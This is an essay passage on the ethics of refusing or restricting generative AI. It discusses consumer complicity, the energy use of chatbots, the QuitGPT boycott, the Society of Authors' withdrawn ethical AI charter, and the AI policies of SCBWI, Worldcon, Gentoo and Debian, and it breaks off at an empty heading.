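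This is a good answer to Bowman's point about money. A student with a free account costs the company something, but she also adds to the number of users it can show investors. If the industry depends more on investors' confidence than on revenue, as Bowman believes, that number matters even more. Investors seem unlikely to keep paying for data centres that nobody uses.

Bowman later added a note calling the argument from usage data "pretty compelling", and supposed that it explained an instinct to boycott these products. Bowman left the original conclusion in place, but it is hard to reconcile with that argument. If mere use adds to a harmful industry's power, and no benefit can excuse an avoidable harm, then nearly all avoidable use of commercial models is wrong. Bowman cannot easily reply that one person's share is too small to matter, because the essay calls any act that causes harm unethical,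 "no matter how small". Bowman's assumptions and Chan's account of demand together make a stronger case for refusal than either essay does alone.

Chan's other reasons do not depend on the industry. Even if volunteers trained an equally good model on work that people had agreed to share, Chan would probably not want to use it. One reason is that Chan sees no point in looking for an author's thinking in code from a model, since nobody was trying to do anything when the model produced it. When copying a short piece of code from a programmers' forum, Chan sometimes retypes it by hand, which helps to show what its author was trying to do. Chan admits, though, to often being one of the many programmers who care only whether code works.

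Another reason Chan refuses to use AI is the influence it could have on colleagues. Chan thinks publishing generated work without saying so would deceive readers, but saying so would suggest to colleagues that the tools are worth using. Chan cannot attach a whole philosophy of careful use to every disclosure, and doubts that readers would follow it. This is a problem for rules that allow AI use if it is disclosed, because each disclosure also promotes the tools. Chan also worries about losing skill. None of Chan's experienced and careful colleagues seems to have lost any, but several changed their minds about AI very quickly, and Chan fears doing the same.

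Chan does not claim that these reasons should persuade anyone else, and admits in a footnote to knowingly doing some unethical things, such as consuming chocolate, coffee and cod. Bowman's theory is therefore more demanding than Chan's, although Chan is stricter in practice.

### Whether one purchase matters

The disagreement about the third step is an old one in consumer ethics. A large company will not notice whether one person buys its product, so it is hard to say why buying it would be wrong. Corey Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, compares two invented shoppers. Aisha finds a beautiful dress on a market cart, and the seller, Bob, tells her that enslaved children made it. If she doesn't buy it, Bob may notice the lost sale and produce less. Carla finds a similar dress in Big Box, a national chain that buys from factories using child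 slavery. Big Box expects some dresses to go unsold, so Carla's refusal changes nothing. Yet most people feel that both women would be complicit if they bought the dresses.

Katz uses a definition by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, under which a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes causally to another's wrong, and knew or should have known that it would. Katz argues that this can include Carla even if her purchase makes no difference, because a person can contribute to an outcome without changing it. If a measure needs three votes and gets four, it would have passed without any one of them, but each vote is still among the causes of its passing. Similarly, if Big Box would stop selling the dresses only when sales fell below 10,000 a year, and a million people buy them, Carla's money still helps keep the trade going.

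Other philosophers say that Carla takes part in a group action with the company or its other customers. Katz thinks this unlikely, because Carla wants a dress and shares no goal with any of them.

Carla's complicity does not settle how wrong her purchase is. Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution, and Carla's contribution is tiny, perhaps even smaller than her share of total sales. Katz borrows an example from Mark Budolfson in which a manufacturer makes 20,000 shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would raise production only if sales reached 18,000. In that case, one extra purchase has almost no chance of affecting production.

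Katz therefore adds reasons that do not depend on results. Knowingly supporting slavery conflicts with Carla's own values, might make her more indifferent to wrongdoing, and shows some disregard for the people enslaved. Katz considers this disregard closer to an offence than to a clear moral wrong. These reasons are enough when an ethically made dress costs the same. If it costs three times as much and Carla is buying for her daughter on a tight budget, she may buy the cheaper one. If she could easily afford the ethically made dress, Katz leans towards saying that she should buy it, but acknowledges the objection that morality would become exhausting if every tiny contribution counted.

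Katz's account, applied to AI, makes it much harder for Bowman to reject the third step. A subscriber's money would contribute to the industry even if a boycott would not weaken it. Bowman might answer that contributing without making a difference is not causing harm, and Katz would largely agree. But Bowman also condemned "any action that empowers" the industry, which is a broader charge than causing harm.

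Katz also compares Carla with someone who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop and so adds nothing to the company's revenue. A person who runs a downloaded model at home is in much the same position. A person with a free chatbot account also pays nothing, but if Chan is right, she still contributes by adding to the usage figures.

The size of the contribution and the difficulty of avoiding it both still matter. If the volunteer editor can switch to an equally good tool from a company that behaves better, she has no excuse for staying. If every alternative adds an hour to each article, and the articles help many readers, a very small share in the industry's wrongs may not be enough reason to stop using the tool. Katz's argument therefore supports choosing suppliers carefully more strongly than it supports giving up generative AI.

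### The comparison with vegetarianism

Philosophers developed much of this debate by asking whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat, and people who refuse to use AI have borrowed the comparison. *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026), a blog post, describes avoiding generative AI as far as possible in daily life by turning off optional AI features, choosing software without them, and neither consuming nor sharing generated articles, pictures or music. It still allows spellcheckers, spam filters and music recommendations. The post presents this as a lifestyle choice and does not judge friends who use chatbots, but it is much more critical of public institutions that adopt AI on a large scale.

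Its most useful argument is that refusing the whole category is easier than deciding which purposes are acceptable. A person can follow such a rule without believing that every use is wrong, just as someone may give up alcohol because she finds it hard to stop at one glass. The rule suits Chan, who fears getting caught up in the hype, but the argument does not justify imposing it on a colleague who has no such trouble.

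The comparison with meat is weaker on harm, because farmers have to kill more animals to keep supplying meat, while a developer does not copy the training books again each time someone asks a chatbot a question. But vegetarians have persuaded restaurants to offer meals without meat, and the post expresses hope for books, music and video games deliberately made without AI. Customers who ask for such works could create a market for them even if nobody notices that these customers don't use ChatGPT.

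### Energy per question and in total

Electricity is a partial exception to the problem of the single purchase, because each question uses some regardless of what other people do. The amount varies enormously, but Google reported in August 2025 that the median text question to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, not counting the energy spent on training. Twenty such questions a day would use about 1.75 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly one six-thousandth of what an average American home uses. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses as much electricity in an hour as 125 of these questions, so the editor might save energy if the chatbot let her switch off her computer an hour sooner.

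AI agents, which carry out many steps for each request, can use far more electricity. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that handling all 13.7 billion of Google's daily searches with agents would require 200 gigawatts, almost half the average load on the American grid. That is about 350 watt-hours a search, roughly 1,500 times Google's figure for a text question. At that rate, twenty searches a day would use about a quarter as much electricity as an American home.

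Total electricity use is also growing fast. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. Those figures cover every kind of computing, not only AI. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the computing power used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months. They also warn of Jevons' paradox, in which making a technology more efficient leads people to use it so much more that total consumption rises.

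Bowman's hope that renewable energy will remove the harm looks too optimistic for now. Luccioni and LaCroix report that companies are building data centres faster than grid connections and renewable supply can keep up, so many recent ones run on on-site fossil-fuel generators. xAI was the first to rely heavily on such generators, at its Colossus 1 data centre, where the gas turbines led to protests and a lawsuit over pollution. New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted data-centre construction.

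Bowman is still right that one person's questions do not decide whether a company builds a data centre. For ordinary text questions, energy use is a weak reason to abstain, and an hour of useful work can easily outweigh it. It is a much stronger reason for someone who leaves agents running all day. Climate concerns also reached Debian's ballot. An organisation that shares them would do more by limiting heavy uses and choosing suppliers with clean power than by banning every question to a chatbot.

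### The boycott of ChatGPT

Big Box cannot tell from one unsold dress that Carla objects to slavery, because customers have many reasons for not buying. The organisers of a boycott solve that problem by announcing their reason. QuitGPT, the largest such campaign against an AI company, began in January 2026. Its organisers told *Raving Against the Machine* that they started it after Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that others joined because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screens résumés with software built on an OpenAI model. At that stage the organisers claimed about 17,000 pledges.

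The campaign grew much larger at the end of February. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for legal guarantees that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Under the terms given in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes".

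In early March QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) says this counted people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott on social media, but NDTV's *Over 2.5 million users boycott ChatGPT* reported that all of them had left the service. By June the claim had reached four million, which Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* traces to website signatures, counts of social media shares and data on app use, so one person could be counted several times. The organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Nobody has verified that figure, and even if it is right, it is about one in 4,500 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. About 40 to 50 people came to the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters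 on 3 March, according to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'*.

App data are better evidence of a real reaction. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that after the Pentagon deal, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% and downloads fell 13%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that weekend. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. The boycott therefore explains only part of its rise.

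On 2 March, three days after reaching the deal, OpenAI announced additional wording that forbids the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) connected the change to a widespread backlash and reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. The boycott was part of that backlash, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the change.

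The phrase "all lawful purposes" stayed in the contract. The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. QuitGPT's organisers had also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by technology companies, and said the boycott would continue until they verified that OpenAI had met all their demands.

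This is some evidence against Bowman's claim that a boycott would not affect the industry's power, although bad publicity probably mattered more than lost subscriptions. Bowman accepts that boycotts can work indirectly by starting conversations and changing minds. The rise in uninstalls also supports Chan's view of usage figures, because journalists reported it as a sign of what the public wanted.

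The campaign gives little support to refusing AI altogether. Its organisers told *Raving Against the Machine* that they "are not an anti-AI movement", and Farrant lists Gemini and Claude among the alternatives they recommended. The organisers credit the campaign's growth partly to the historian Rutger Bregman's advice that effective boycotts are narrow and easy. Switching chatbots takes little effort, so ChatGPT's users are in Carla's position when the better dress costs the same. But a user who moved to Claude for reasons of conscience became a customer of a company that had kept a library of pirated books.

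In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called in September for the public to boycott the whole technology until developers can make it reliable. He fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens or attacks on critical infrastructure, though he does not expect AI to exterminate humanity. He exempts search engines and route planners, which behave predictably.

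### How many non-users refuse on ethical grounds

Surveys of the general public rarely separate ethical refusal from lack of interest. The clearest figure comes from *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, which covered 868 scientists who program, mostly at American universities, in the summer of 2025. Those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had given them up, were asked to explain why in their own words. Of the 210 answers, 45 (21%) cited ethical concerns. The same number cited a wish to develop or keep their own skills, 42 said they had no need for the tools, 41 said the tools saved no time, and 40 complained of errors. An answer could give more than one reason.

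The 45 are about 5% of everyone surveyed. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and professional groups, so neither percentage applies to scientists in general. Some of the ethical answers were also less absolute than they sound. One respondent wrote that the environmental and social effects were not "worth the small amount of time they would save me". That person weighed the harms against the time saved, and might decide differently about a tool that saved more time.

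Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 67% of American adults who do not use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who call it not at all likely. Only 5% think it very or extremely likely. Pew ran the survey in the week before the Pentagon deal. The Next Web (2026) reports that about half of American adults do not use chatbots and that 60% of these non-users give lack of interest as their reason. Someone who objects to AI on principle might well choose that answer, as might someone who has never needed a chatbot.

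The same difficulty affects the Italian survey in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025). Of 373 non-users, 151 did not know about chatbots or could not use them, while 222 preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. Anyone who refused on ethical grounds must be in the second group, but the survey did not count them separately. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability, which suggests that some would start using chatbots if the products improved.

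Refusal is far more common among artists. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 85% of the visual artists polled refused to use generative AI at all. Artists have more at stake than most people because the tools compete with them for work, but artists who feel strongly about the tools may also be more likely to answer. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a small study of queer artists, reports that respondents to its recruitment survey were disproportionately hostile to generative AI. It therefore examines the reasons for that hostility and does not claim that its participants represent queer artists as a whole.

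## The Society of Authors and its withdrawn charter on ethical AI use

Writers, like visual artists, compete with generative AI for paid work, so their professional bodies have to decide what to ask of publishers that use it. On 14 October 2026, the Society of Authors, a British trade union with about 12,500 members, launched a charter of conditions for such use. It withdrew the charter a week later, after an outcry among its own members. Hardly anyone in the dispute defended the tools. The society's leaders and their critics agreed that developers had wronged authors, but disagreed about whether an organisation that believes this should set terms for using the tools.

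### What signatories promised

The society drew up the charter with the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, and with writers' organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026), the society's launch announcement, presented it as a way to fill the gap left by governments' failure to regulate AI. The novelists Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier backed the charter, and the chair of the society's board promised to encourage publishers to sign.

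Individual authors were not the intended signatories. The charter was for publishers, agencies, prize bodies and similar organisations, which could join by filling in an online form. Under the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), each signatory promised to:

- assess the risks of any proposed use, including the risks to intellectual property, personal data and creators' livelihoods
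- publish a policy explaining when it uses generative AI and when it does not
- get consent before using a creator's work to train a model or to make a new work
- favour developers that license their training data and are open about it, "where viable alternatives exist"
- disclose AI-generated content that forms a significant part of a published work, and expect creators to do the same.

Suppose a small publisher wants a chatbot to read each manuscript and draft its back-cover blurb. Under the charter, it would first have to consider the risks, including the loss of work for the freelancer who used to write the blurbs. It would need the rights holder's permission before putting a manuscript into the chatbot. It would look for a developer with licensed training data, but could use an ordinary chatbot if it found no good alternative. It would have to explain all this on its website, and could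 then go ahead. The charter is therefore a form of context-specific assessment, with consent as its firmest condition.

The charter requires the creator's consent for training a model on a work or making a new work from it, but only the rights holder's permission for putting existing work into an AI system in any other way. If an illustrator has sold the copyright in a picture, the publisher that bought it could, under the charter, have a chatbot catalogue or describe the picture without the illustrator's consent.

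The society conceded that meeting these conditions would not make the tools ethical. The charter lists the use of creative work without permission or payment, the displacement of creators, market dilution and environmental damage, and continues: "Truly ethical generative AI technology depends on correcting and regulating these issues." The society intended the conditions to reduce the harm until that happened.

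### The case for common standards

The launch went badly on social media, and the next day the society's chief executive published a defence in *CEO Blog*. Ganley (2026) apologised for failing to communicate the charter's purpose and insisted that the society's opposition to generative AI had not changed. Ganley argued that a growing number of organisations in the publishing industry use generative AI, and that some people in them use it "in the shadows", where nobody can monitor it or understand its effects. Authors who don't know about this use cannot object to it.

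The society therefore wanted every publisher to state publicly whether, where and how it uses AI. If a publisher believed it had a good case for using AI, for instance in data analysis or summarising, the charter would limit the harm to authors and the environment. Ganley also argued that the society could not protect authors, illustrators and translators on its own and needed some influence over companies that do not share its view.

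Ganley gave no figures for hidden use, but even if only a few publishers put manuscripts into chatbots without telling the authors, a public policy would help those authors.

In the same post, Ganley wrote that there "can never be any truly ethical use of generative AI", because of how developers trained the models, the environmental impact and the harm to disempowered communities. The charter, by contrast, had suggested that the technology could become ethical after reforms, and its title implied that organisations could use it ethically in the meantime.

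### What members objected to

In the blog post *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, the novelist KJ Charles, a member of the society, agreed with Ganley that no use of generative AI is truly ethical and asked why the society had then published a charter that implied otherwise. Charles called the plan naive about publishers. Charles argued that publishers hoping to employ fewer people by using AI already know it will eliminate jobs, and that anyone who follows the news has heard about the environmental damage. Reading a charter would not persuade such a publisher to retrain the copy editors it meant to dismiss, or to pay for a model trained only on licensed work.

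Charles thought the charter would let a publisher put a "We're Ethical!" badge on its website and borrow the society's reputation, with no inspections and no consequences for breaking the promises. Charles overstated the case in writing that the charter required no action, because publishing a policy and asking for consent are actions, and anyone could see whether a publisher had put a policy online. But an author would have had little chance of finding out whether a publisher had assessed the risks, or whether an employee had pasted her manuscript into a chatbot.

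Charles also complained that the society had signed in its members' names without consulting them. As far as Charles could see, the partner bodies had not consulted their members either. Members who use AI for research could have made the same complaint if the society had signed a declaration against all use of AI without asking them. A vote would have answered this complaint, but not the one about the word "ethical". Even with a large majority behind it, the charter would have lent the society's approval to tools trained on unlicensed books, whose legal status is still in dispute.

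The society had asked its members to vote on AI before. The Indiependent's *SOA Takes Stand* reports that they approved a resolution on AI at a meeting where they rejected a proposed statement on Gaza by 53% to 47%, so they do not approve every proposal.

### The withdrawal

By 19 October the society was surveying its members. Its *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) asked whether a charter that encourages accountability had any value in principle, and what changes members would like. It gave two examples, dropping the word "ethical" from the title and replacing the word "promote". Members could therefore raise both complaints, although the society should have held a vote before the launch.

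Two days later the society withdrew. In a short notice, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, Davis (2026) explained that it needed time to listen to its members. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) linked the decision to the backlash and to Ganley's attempt to clarify the society's position. According to Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, Ganley said the society would take its members' views back to the other bodies behind the charter. The withdrawal applied only to the society.

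The society put the next steps on the agenda of its annual general meeting on 19 November, but the outcome had not been widely reported by early December. The withdrawal therefore shows that many members were angry, but not whether most wanted a better charter or none at all. Angry replies on social media are a weak guide to the views of 12,500 members, especially when anyone can reply.

The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, surveyed 13,574 of its members. Publishers Weekly reports that of those who knew developers had trained AI on their work, only 7% had given permission. Most respondents did not oppose training as such, but wanted to be asked for permission (91%), paid fairly (96%) and credited (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence. Members of a licensing society may favour licences more than other writers do, but the answers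 suggest that many authors object to training without agreed terms and would accept it on the right ones.

They might still have rejected the charter. Under it, publishers were to get consent for their own uses of a work, but the developers of most of the tools had never asked for consent or paid. Publishers could still use those tools whenever they found no viable alternative.

### A children's writers' society that refuses

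The Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators (SCBWI) opposes any use of text-prompted generative AI in writing, illustrating, translating or otherwise creating children's books, according to its *Generative AI Policy* (2023). One reason is that developers copied human work without credit or payment. SCBWI also doubts that AI produces unique and meaningful work. It believes that making a children's book is necessarily long, difficult and personal, and that its members owe young readers books made this way. A model trained entirely on licensed work would meet the first objection but probably not the others, so SCBWI would probably still oppose using it.

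In September 2026 SCBWI added rules to enforce its position. Members may not use generative AI to produce, rewrite, illustrate or alter any part of the work they enter for its awards, grants, showcases and critiques, or sell through its online bookstore. They must tick a box declaring that they used none, and they have until 31 December 2026 to remove AI-generated material from the society's website. SCBWI can disqualify an entry or take back an award, and it may ask finalists for sketches, early drafts or layered image files. A panel drawn from its advisory council will consider suspected cases individually, without AI detection software.

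AI detectors can wrongly flag honest writers, while a request for drafts gives writers a chance to defend themselves. But only finalists can expect such a request, so for everyone else the rule depends on the honesty of the person ticking the box. A cheat could also use a model to produce the early drafts. The rule's scope is unclear too. An author who asks a chatbot what badgers eat and then writes every word of the story herself has not used AI to generate or alter the work, but she may not be able to truthfully declare that she used none "in the creation" of her text.

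SCBWI was also in a better position to refuse than the Society of Authors. It was setting rules for members in its own competitions, and it can withhold a prize from anyone who breaks them. The Society of Authors wanted to influence publishers, which it does not control and which could have ignored a ban on generative AI.

Some publishers refuse generative AI without any encouragement, so they were not the ones the charter needed to reach. In November, IFWG Publishing, a small publisher of speculative fiction, complained in *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) that AI-made submissions were increasing and wasting its editors' time. It promised never to publish text or images created in any way by generative AI and never to willingly pass its books to AI models, and it has put clauses to this effect in all its contracts. It still accepts modern tools that help creators without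 replacing them, so someone at the company will have to judge which tools those are.

### ChatGPT at the World Science Fiction Convention

A similar quarrel had broken out in 2025, when the volunteers organising that year's World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, in Seattle used ChatGPT to help vet panellists. File 770's *Seattle Worldcon 2025 Tells How ChatGPT Was Used in Panelist Selection Process* (2025) reproduces their explanation that they had already chosen the panellists and used ChatGPT only to find material about them, which people then reviewed.

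Kathy Bond (2025) at first defended the method in *Statement From Worldcon Chair*, writing that it had saved "literally hundreds of hours" of volunteers' time, that nobody had lost a place because of the AI search alone, and that the vetting was more accurate once people had checked any adverse results. The time saved is the organisers' own estimate. Checking adverse results would catch scandals that ChatGPT had invented, but not real ones it had missed.

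Two days later, in *Apology and Response From Chair* (Seattle Worldcon 2025, 2025), Bond apologised for using ChatGPT and called her first statement flawed. In *May 6th Statement From Chair and Program Division Head* (Bond and Morgan, 2025), SunnyJim Morgan, who ran the programme, also apologised, saying that OpenAI had built its tool by stealing from artists and writers. Gizmodo (2025) reported that three people involved had resigned, including two administrators of the Hugo Awards, the convention's prizes, although the organisers had not used ChatGPT for the awards. The author Mia Tsai organised a one-day alternative event across the street. In *Mia Tsai Announces ConCurrent Seattle as Alternative Program to 2025 Worldcon* (File 770, 2025), Tsai called the use of ChatGPT a breach of trust towards writers whose work developers had stolen.

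Bond's first statement did not mention how OpenAI had made the tool, which was what many of the convention's own writers cared about. They objected to the use even if every result was correct. The statement might have been enough if the only question had been whether the benefits outweighed the errors that remained after checking. A charity that used ChatGPT to sort its post would probably not have faced the same anger, because the people it serves do not believe that OpenAI robbed them. An assessment of a particular use should include whether it betrays the trust of the people it is meant to serve, and an organisation of writers needs a much larger benefit to justify such a use than most organisations do.

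### Whether setting conditions legitimises a practice

Charles's objection to the charter applies to any organisation that thinks a practice is wrong and is considering rules for it:

1. The practice is wrong even when people follow the rules.
2. Rules from a respected organisation imply that anyone who follows them is acting acceptably.
3. This protects the practice from criticism or encourages more of it.
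4. So the organisation should not set rules.

Ganley's reply is that publishers will use AI anyway, and that refusing to set rules leaves authors with no protection.

The second step does not hold for all rules. In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester discussed the rule that if someone is going to commit a murder, he ought to do it gently. Accepting that rule does not mean approving of gentle murders. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a rule about what a person must do if she is going to do something wrong. Similarly, a clinic that gives clean needles to heroin users does not recommend heroin. Ganley can therefore consistently believe that all use of generative AI is unethical and that publishers who use it should at least ask authors first.

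But the charter's wording did imply approval. A charter for the ethical use of something implies that its use can be ethical, even if the charter also reduces harm. Signatories promised to "promote responsible and ethical use", and one stated aim was "to encourage the ethical adoption of generative AI services". Yet Ganley wrote a day after the launch that "we do not encourage generative AI use". The changes suggested in the survey would have removed much of this conflict. The society could have kept every practical promise under a title such as "What authors expect of publishers that use AI".

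That version might have attracted fewer signatures, because a publisher has much more reason to sign a document that describes it as ethical than one that describes its conduct as a wrong to be limited. If so, describing publishers as ethical both attracted them to the charter and offended members.

The third step, that approval leads to more use, is a prediction that nobody had time to test in a week. Jonathan Chan similarly worried that each disclosure of AI use advertises the tools to colleagues. The risk is greatest when a badge takes no effort to earn, because readers then cannot tell a careful publisher from a careless one. The charter's promise of consent would have constrained a publisher that wanted to imitate an illustrator's style, but only if someone found out.

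Ganley's reply also needs evidence that rules would change what people do, and its best support is the danger of secrecy. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) discusses a book that Hachette withdrew. The author denied using AI herself but said that an acquaintance she had hired to work on an earlier version had used AI tools. The article argues that distrust pushes AI use further into secrecy. A charter would make disclosure normal, which should help. Yet a voluntary promise to disclose is hard to keep when disclosure brings the reaction that Worldcon's organisers faced. People will admit to using AI only if the consequences are milder than those of being caught, and critics who treat every admission as a scandal make that less likely.

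The society can act on AI without setting rules for publishers. It had lobbied for years on copyright, and in March 2026 the British government dropped a proposed copyright exception for AI training. Voluntary codes might weaken such campaigns, since ministers can cite them as a reason not to legislate. Also in March 2026, the society launched a free "Human Authored" label, which authors can put on the back covers of books they have registered. The Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026) reports that the Society of Authors developed the scheme with the American Authors Guild. The label does not imply that AI use is acceptable. It informs readers about how an author wrote a book, but gives the author no information about what her publisher does with the manuscript.

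Authors can protect themselves by contract without endorsing AI. IFWG's clauses are one example. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, won another in its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios. The studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and cannot require writers to use AI. The union can take a breach to arbitration, so enforcement does not depend on a studio's goodwill. An author whose contract forbids her publisher to put her manuscript into a chatbot has a similar remedy. But a new writer with a single offer may have little power to insist on such a clause, so a union might do more good by providing a model clause and legal help than by asking publishers to sign a pledge.

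## Gentoo's ban and Debian's vote on AI-assisted contributions

The Society of Authors could only ask publishers to follow its rules, but the members of a volunteer software project decide what goes into its product. Gentoo and Debian each produce a Linux distribution, an operating system that combines the Linux kernel, the core program, with thousands of other programs. Outside developers, known as "upstream", write most of these programs. The distribution's volunteers write the files that build and install each one, along with documentation, fixes and bug reports.

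In April 2024 Gentoo banned AI-assisted contributions from its volunteers. In August 2026 Debian's developers voted down a similar ban, although many of them shared Gentoo's concerns.

### Gentoo's ban

Górny (2024), the developer who proposed the ban, announced that Gentoo's seven-member council had approved it unanimously. Volunteers may not use AI tools to create code, documentation, bug reports or forum posts for the project. Gentoo can still package AI software, and programs whose upstream developers used AI.

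The council gives three grounds for the ban in Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024). The first is copyright. An AI tool might reproduce someone else's code, which would expose Gentoo to a copyright claim. It might also produce code in which nobody owns the copyright, which would weaken copyleft licences. These licences let anyone change and share a program on condition that they pass on the same freedoms. Copyright owners enforce that condition, so it can't be enforced on code without an owner.

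The second ground is quality. The council accepts that LLMs can help a careful person, but it does not think it can rely on every contributor to be careful. The third is ethics, where the council lists copyright violations in training, energy and water use, harm to employees, worse service for customers, and help for spammers and scammers.

Some Gentoo users objected to the ban. heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* quotes a forum user who asked whether Gentoo should also ban Stack Overflow, a website from which programmers often copy code they do not understand. A contributor recovering from a repetitive strain injury warned that they could contribute less under a ban, because a model could type the routine parts of the code for them, but the policy makes no exception for disability.

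The ban still appears to be in force. Gentoo has announced no repeal, and in November 2026 Librecast (2026), a networking project that refuses AI, linked to the policy as an example. Gentoo has also started to leave GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, for Codeberg, a smaller German host. heise's *Too much Copilot* reports that Gentoo is leaving because of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant.

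### The debate in Debian before the vote

Gentoo's decision prompted a Debian developer, Tiago Bortoletto Vaz, to suggest a similar policy in May 2024. *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that Vaz believed some people applying to join the project were already submitting AI-generated text, but he declined to give examples. Few people in the discussion liked the tools, but there was also little support for a ban. Vaz concluded that Debian was far from a consensus.

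The subject came up again in February 2026, when Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft resolution, *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, that would permit AI use under certain conditions. Nussbaum had used AI tools to improve the draft, and one of them had suggested the condition about keeping confidential information out of AI tools. *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a reply on the mailing list, objected that the draft played down the ethics. It argued that AI companies were trying to make everyone complicit in their conduct and that Debian should take a clear stand against them.

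### The eight proposals

By mid-August the ballot had eight proposals, along with "None of the above". The last column of the table gives the number of voters who ranked each proposal above that option and the number who ranked it below.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Disclosure of AI use | Above / below "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban LLM contributions via the Social Contract | Forbid any contribution made with AI assistance | None needed | 144 / 257 |
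| 2. Allow with conditions | Allow AI if contributors check the tool's terms and the licensing, understand the work, and discuss bulk changes first | Expected for substantial use | 267 / 139 |
| 3. Reject LLMs as far as practical | Ask everyone to avoid AI, require people to write their own messages, and discipline those who don't | Required | 176 / 230 |
| 4. Accept AI for Debian-specific work | Allow AI, without endorsing it, if submitters can explain and defend the work | Expected | 259 / 146 |
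| 5. Responsible Use of Generative AI | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI, and apply the usual standards | Encouraged | 281 / 126 |
| 6. A cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI where practical, and let maintainers refuse AI-assisted work | Encouraged | 276 / 133 |
| 7. Debian is created by humans | Forbid submitting AI output, but allow AI for research and criticism | None needed | 213 / 192 |
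| 8. Climate destruction is a deal breaker | Condemn LLM use but not LLM users, and encourage people to avoid AI where practical | Appreciated | 225 / 176 |

None of the proposals would have removed upstream programs written with AI. The proposed ban left open the possibility of covering them later, and Ian Jackson, who proposed the third text, called a complete ban impractical because so many upstream developers use the tools.

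Matthias Geiger, who proposed the ban, wanted to write it into the Social Contract, Debian's statement of principles. His reasons resemble Gentoo's, but two are more specific to Debian. The project's packaging conventions have changed over the decades, so a model may mix old and new ones in a single package, a mistake that an expert could spot but a beginner could not. AI companies collecting training data also sent so many requests to Debian's websites that parts of them became unreachable, and administrators had to install checks on visitors.

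Marc Haber proposed the text that won Debian's vote. It accepts that AI can free volunteers' time for work that needs judgement, and it keeps contributors responsible for whatever they submit. They should understand, review and test AI output, and avoid submitting anything whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify. They must not give confidential material to outside AI services without permission. The text takes no position on whether anyone owns the copyright in AI output.

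The argument for this approach is that Debian already had the rules it needed. In the blog post *Optimistic take on AI*, Debian voter Mahinovs (2026) points out that the project does not require anyone to use sustainable electricity for other kinds of work, and asks why AI should be different. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* is more doubtful, noting that the text relies entirely on human review and adds no new check.

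### How Debian counts votes

Voters rank the options and may rank several of them equally. The count treats every pair of options as a separate contest and finds how many voters put one above the other. It then has three steps:

1. At least 49 voters must rank an option above "None of the above". The threshold is three times half the square root of the number of eligible voters, which was 1,045.
2. The option must also beat "None of the above". A simple majority is enough for most proposals, but an amendment to the Social Contract needs three votes in favour for each one against.
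3. Among the options that remain, the one that beats every other in their two-way contests wins. A further rule settles cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Hertzog's ranking in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026) put proposals 2 and 4 first, then 6 and 8, then the eventual winner, then "None of the above", and the three bans last. Because one ballot counts in many contests, Hertzog's counted against the winner in its contest with proposal 2, but for the winner against the full ban and "None of the above".

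### What the result says about opinion in the project

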